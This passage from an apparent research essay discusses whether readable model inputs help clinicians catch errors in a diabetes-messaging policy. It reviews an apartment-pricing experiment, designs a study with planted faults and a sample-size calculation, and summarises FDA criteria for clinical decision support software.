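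People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but this didn't lead them to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model fail. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced the apartment. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed its cause. Repeating the experiment with prices typical of the whole country gave the same result.

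Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments in a further experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates before seeing it. Both remedies would be easy to copy in a clinic. An educator could record her own plan before seeing the model's, and the software could flag patients unlike those in the training data.

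The participants were not experts, and an experienced educator might notice a strange patient more readily than a layperson notices a strange apartment. Still, participants who could predict the model well were not better at catching its errors, so the experiment separates two abilities that the word "simulatability" tends to lump together as understanding. Participants had the most difficulty when they could see eight weights, and even a weighted-sum version of the best diabetes policy would have 52.

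### An experiment that changes only the representation

None of these experiments varies the representation. The apartment study varied the number of features and whether participants could see the weights, but all eight features had familiar names. The medical studies varied what clinicians saw alongside the same advice. An experiment to test whether clinician-informed representations help educators understand a policy has to vary whether the policy's inputs have clinical meaning while keeping the quality of its advice fixed.

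The policies in the diabetes study can't be used for this as they are. Most of those built on embeddings did no better than random targeting, so educators might reject their advice simply because it is worse. One workable design is:

1. Build one policy on the TIDE subset and another on TS2Vec coordinates, with the same kind of rule (for example, a tree with eight leaves) and the same four message types.
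2. Choose cases in which both policies give the same recommendation, with a message recommended in half of them, so that an educator who always predicts "no message" scores only 50%.
3. Plant the same faults in both versions of some cases.
4. Randomly assign each educator to one policy, with equal time to study it.
5. For every case, show the glucose chart and the policy's inputs, and record the educator's own plan and her prediction of the policy's recommendation. Then reveal the recommendation and record her final plan, any fault she reports and the time she took.

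The choice of faults will largely determine the result. Suppose a data error gives the policy a TIR of 30% for the 13-year-old when her chart shows 52%. An educator using the clinician-informed policy can compare the two numbers and see the error. With the embedding, the same error changes a few coordinates that nobody can read. Named inputs should help with this kind of fault, but much less when the policy recommends a message about highs to a patient who is mostly low, since that mistake is obvious from the recommendation alone. The experiment should include both kinds of fault, with results reported separately for each.

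A planted fault also has to be a clear mistake. Tang, Modi and colleagues found that several treatments can be nearly equivalent, so an educator who accepts an unusual recommendation may be making a reasonable choice. Testing the faults on experienced educators first, as the eye-tracking researchers did with their scenarios, would remove the doubtful ones.

Using only cases on which the policies agree would leave out the cases where feature names may matter most. The researchers could give a third group the clinician-informed policy with its feature names replaced by codes such as "input 4". The rule and recommendations would stay the same, so any difference between this group and the one that sees the original names would come from the names alone.

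### How many clinicians it would take

Suppose educators predict 70% of recommendations correctly with the embedding and 80% with the clinician-informed policy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

independent judgements. But repeated judgements by one educator are related, like days from one patient in the correlations. If ρ is the share of the variation that lies between educators and each judges m cases, the number of judgements has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table takes ρ as 0.1, which is a guess that a pilot would have to check.

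| Cases per educator | Judgements per group | Educators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 560 | 56 |
| 20 | 860 | 43 |
| 40 | 1,440 | 36 |

With 20 cases each, the experiment needs 86 educators in total, the same as the number of doctors Nagendran and colleagues recruited. Each additional case reduces the number of educators needed by less, and even with unlimited cases the experiment would still need at least about 29 per group. Testing whether educators detect faults takes more people because only some cases contain a fault. If five of the 20 cases are faulty, the same difference of 70% against 80% requires 82 educators per group.

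The analysis has to account for this structure, for instance by comparing one score per educator. The intensive-care simulation shows how easily the structure is overlooked. Its confidence interval for the 46%, from 40% to 52%, matches what 228 independent trials would give, but six scenarios and 228 trials suggest that 38 doctors each completed six trials.

A single clinic doesn't employ 86 diabetes educators, but it could have each educator use both policies, in random order and on different cases, so that differences in skill cancel out. If the advantage of named features were the same for everyone, about 14 educators with 20 cases per policy would be enough. However, what they learn from the first policy could affect how they read the second, and 14 people may not be typical of the profession.

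### What US regulators ask for

US law makes the ability to review a recommendation part of the test for whether software counts as a medical device. Decision-support software escapes that status only if it meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency reads them:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a measuring system.
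- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss.
- It supports a professional's decision and doesn't replace it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs in plain language and explain why they are relevant. Named features would largely meet this recommendation, which would be very hard to meet with TS2Vec coordinates. But the FDA also recommends describing how the developers built and validated the algorithm, the data they used, the results of clinical studies, and anything unusual or missing in the current patient's data.

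In one of its examples, a hypothetical program ranks treatments for depression using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and shows the clinician exactly which information it uses. The program still fails because the clinician can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match the patient. So named features alone would not satisfy the fourth criterion.

The diabetes policy would probably count as a device however readable its rule is, because FDA treats continuous glucose readings as a pattern, and software that analyses them fails the first criterion. A sepsis policy would face a different obstacle, since FDA considers that professionals have too little time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. Software that counts as a device can still be used, but it comes under FDA oversight. The fourth criterion is more likely to determine whether a policy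 for arthritis drugs, for example, counts as a device, because its inputs come from ordinary records and the doctor has time to think.

The guidance warns against overloading the user with information, which fits the results of the apartment experiment. It also says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their software meets the criterion. It doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score, so a developer could satisfy the recommendation with a questionnaire about clarity or an experiment in which clinicians have to find planted faults.
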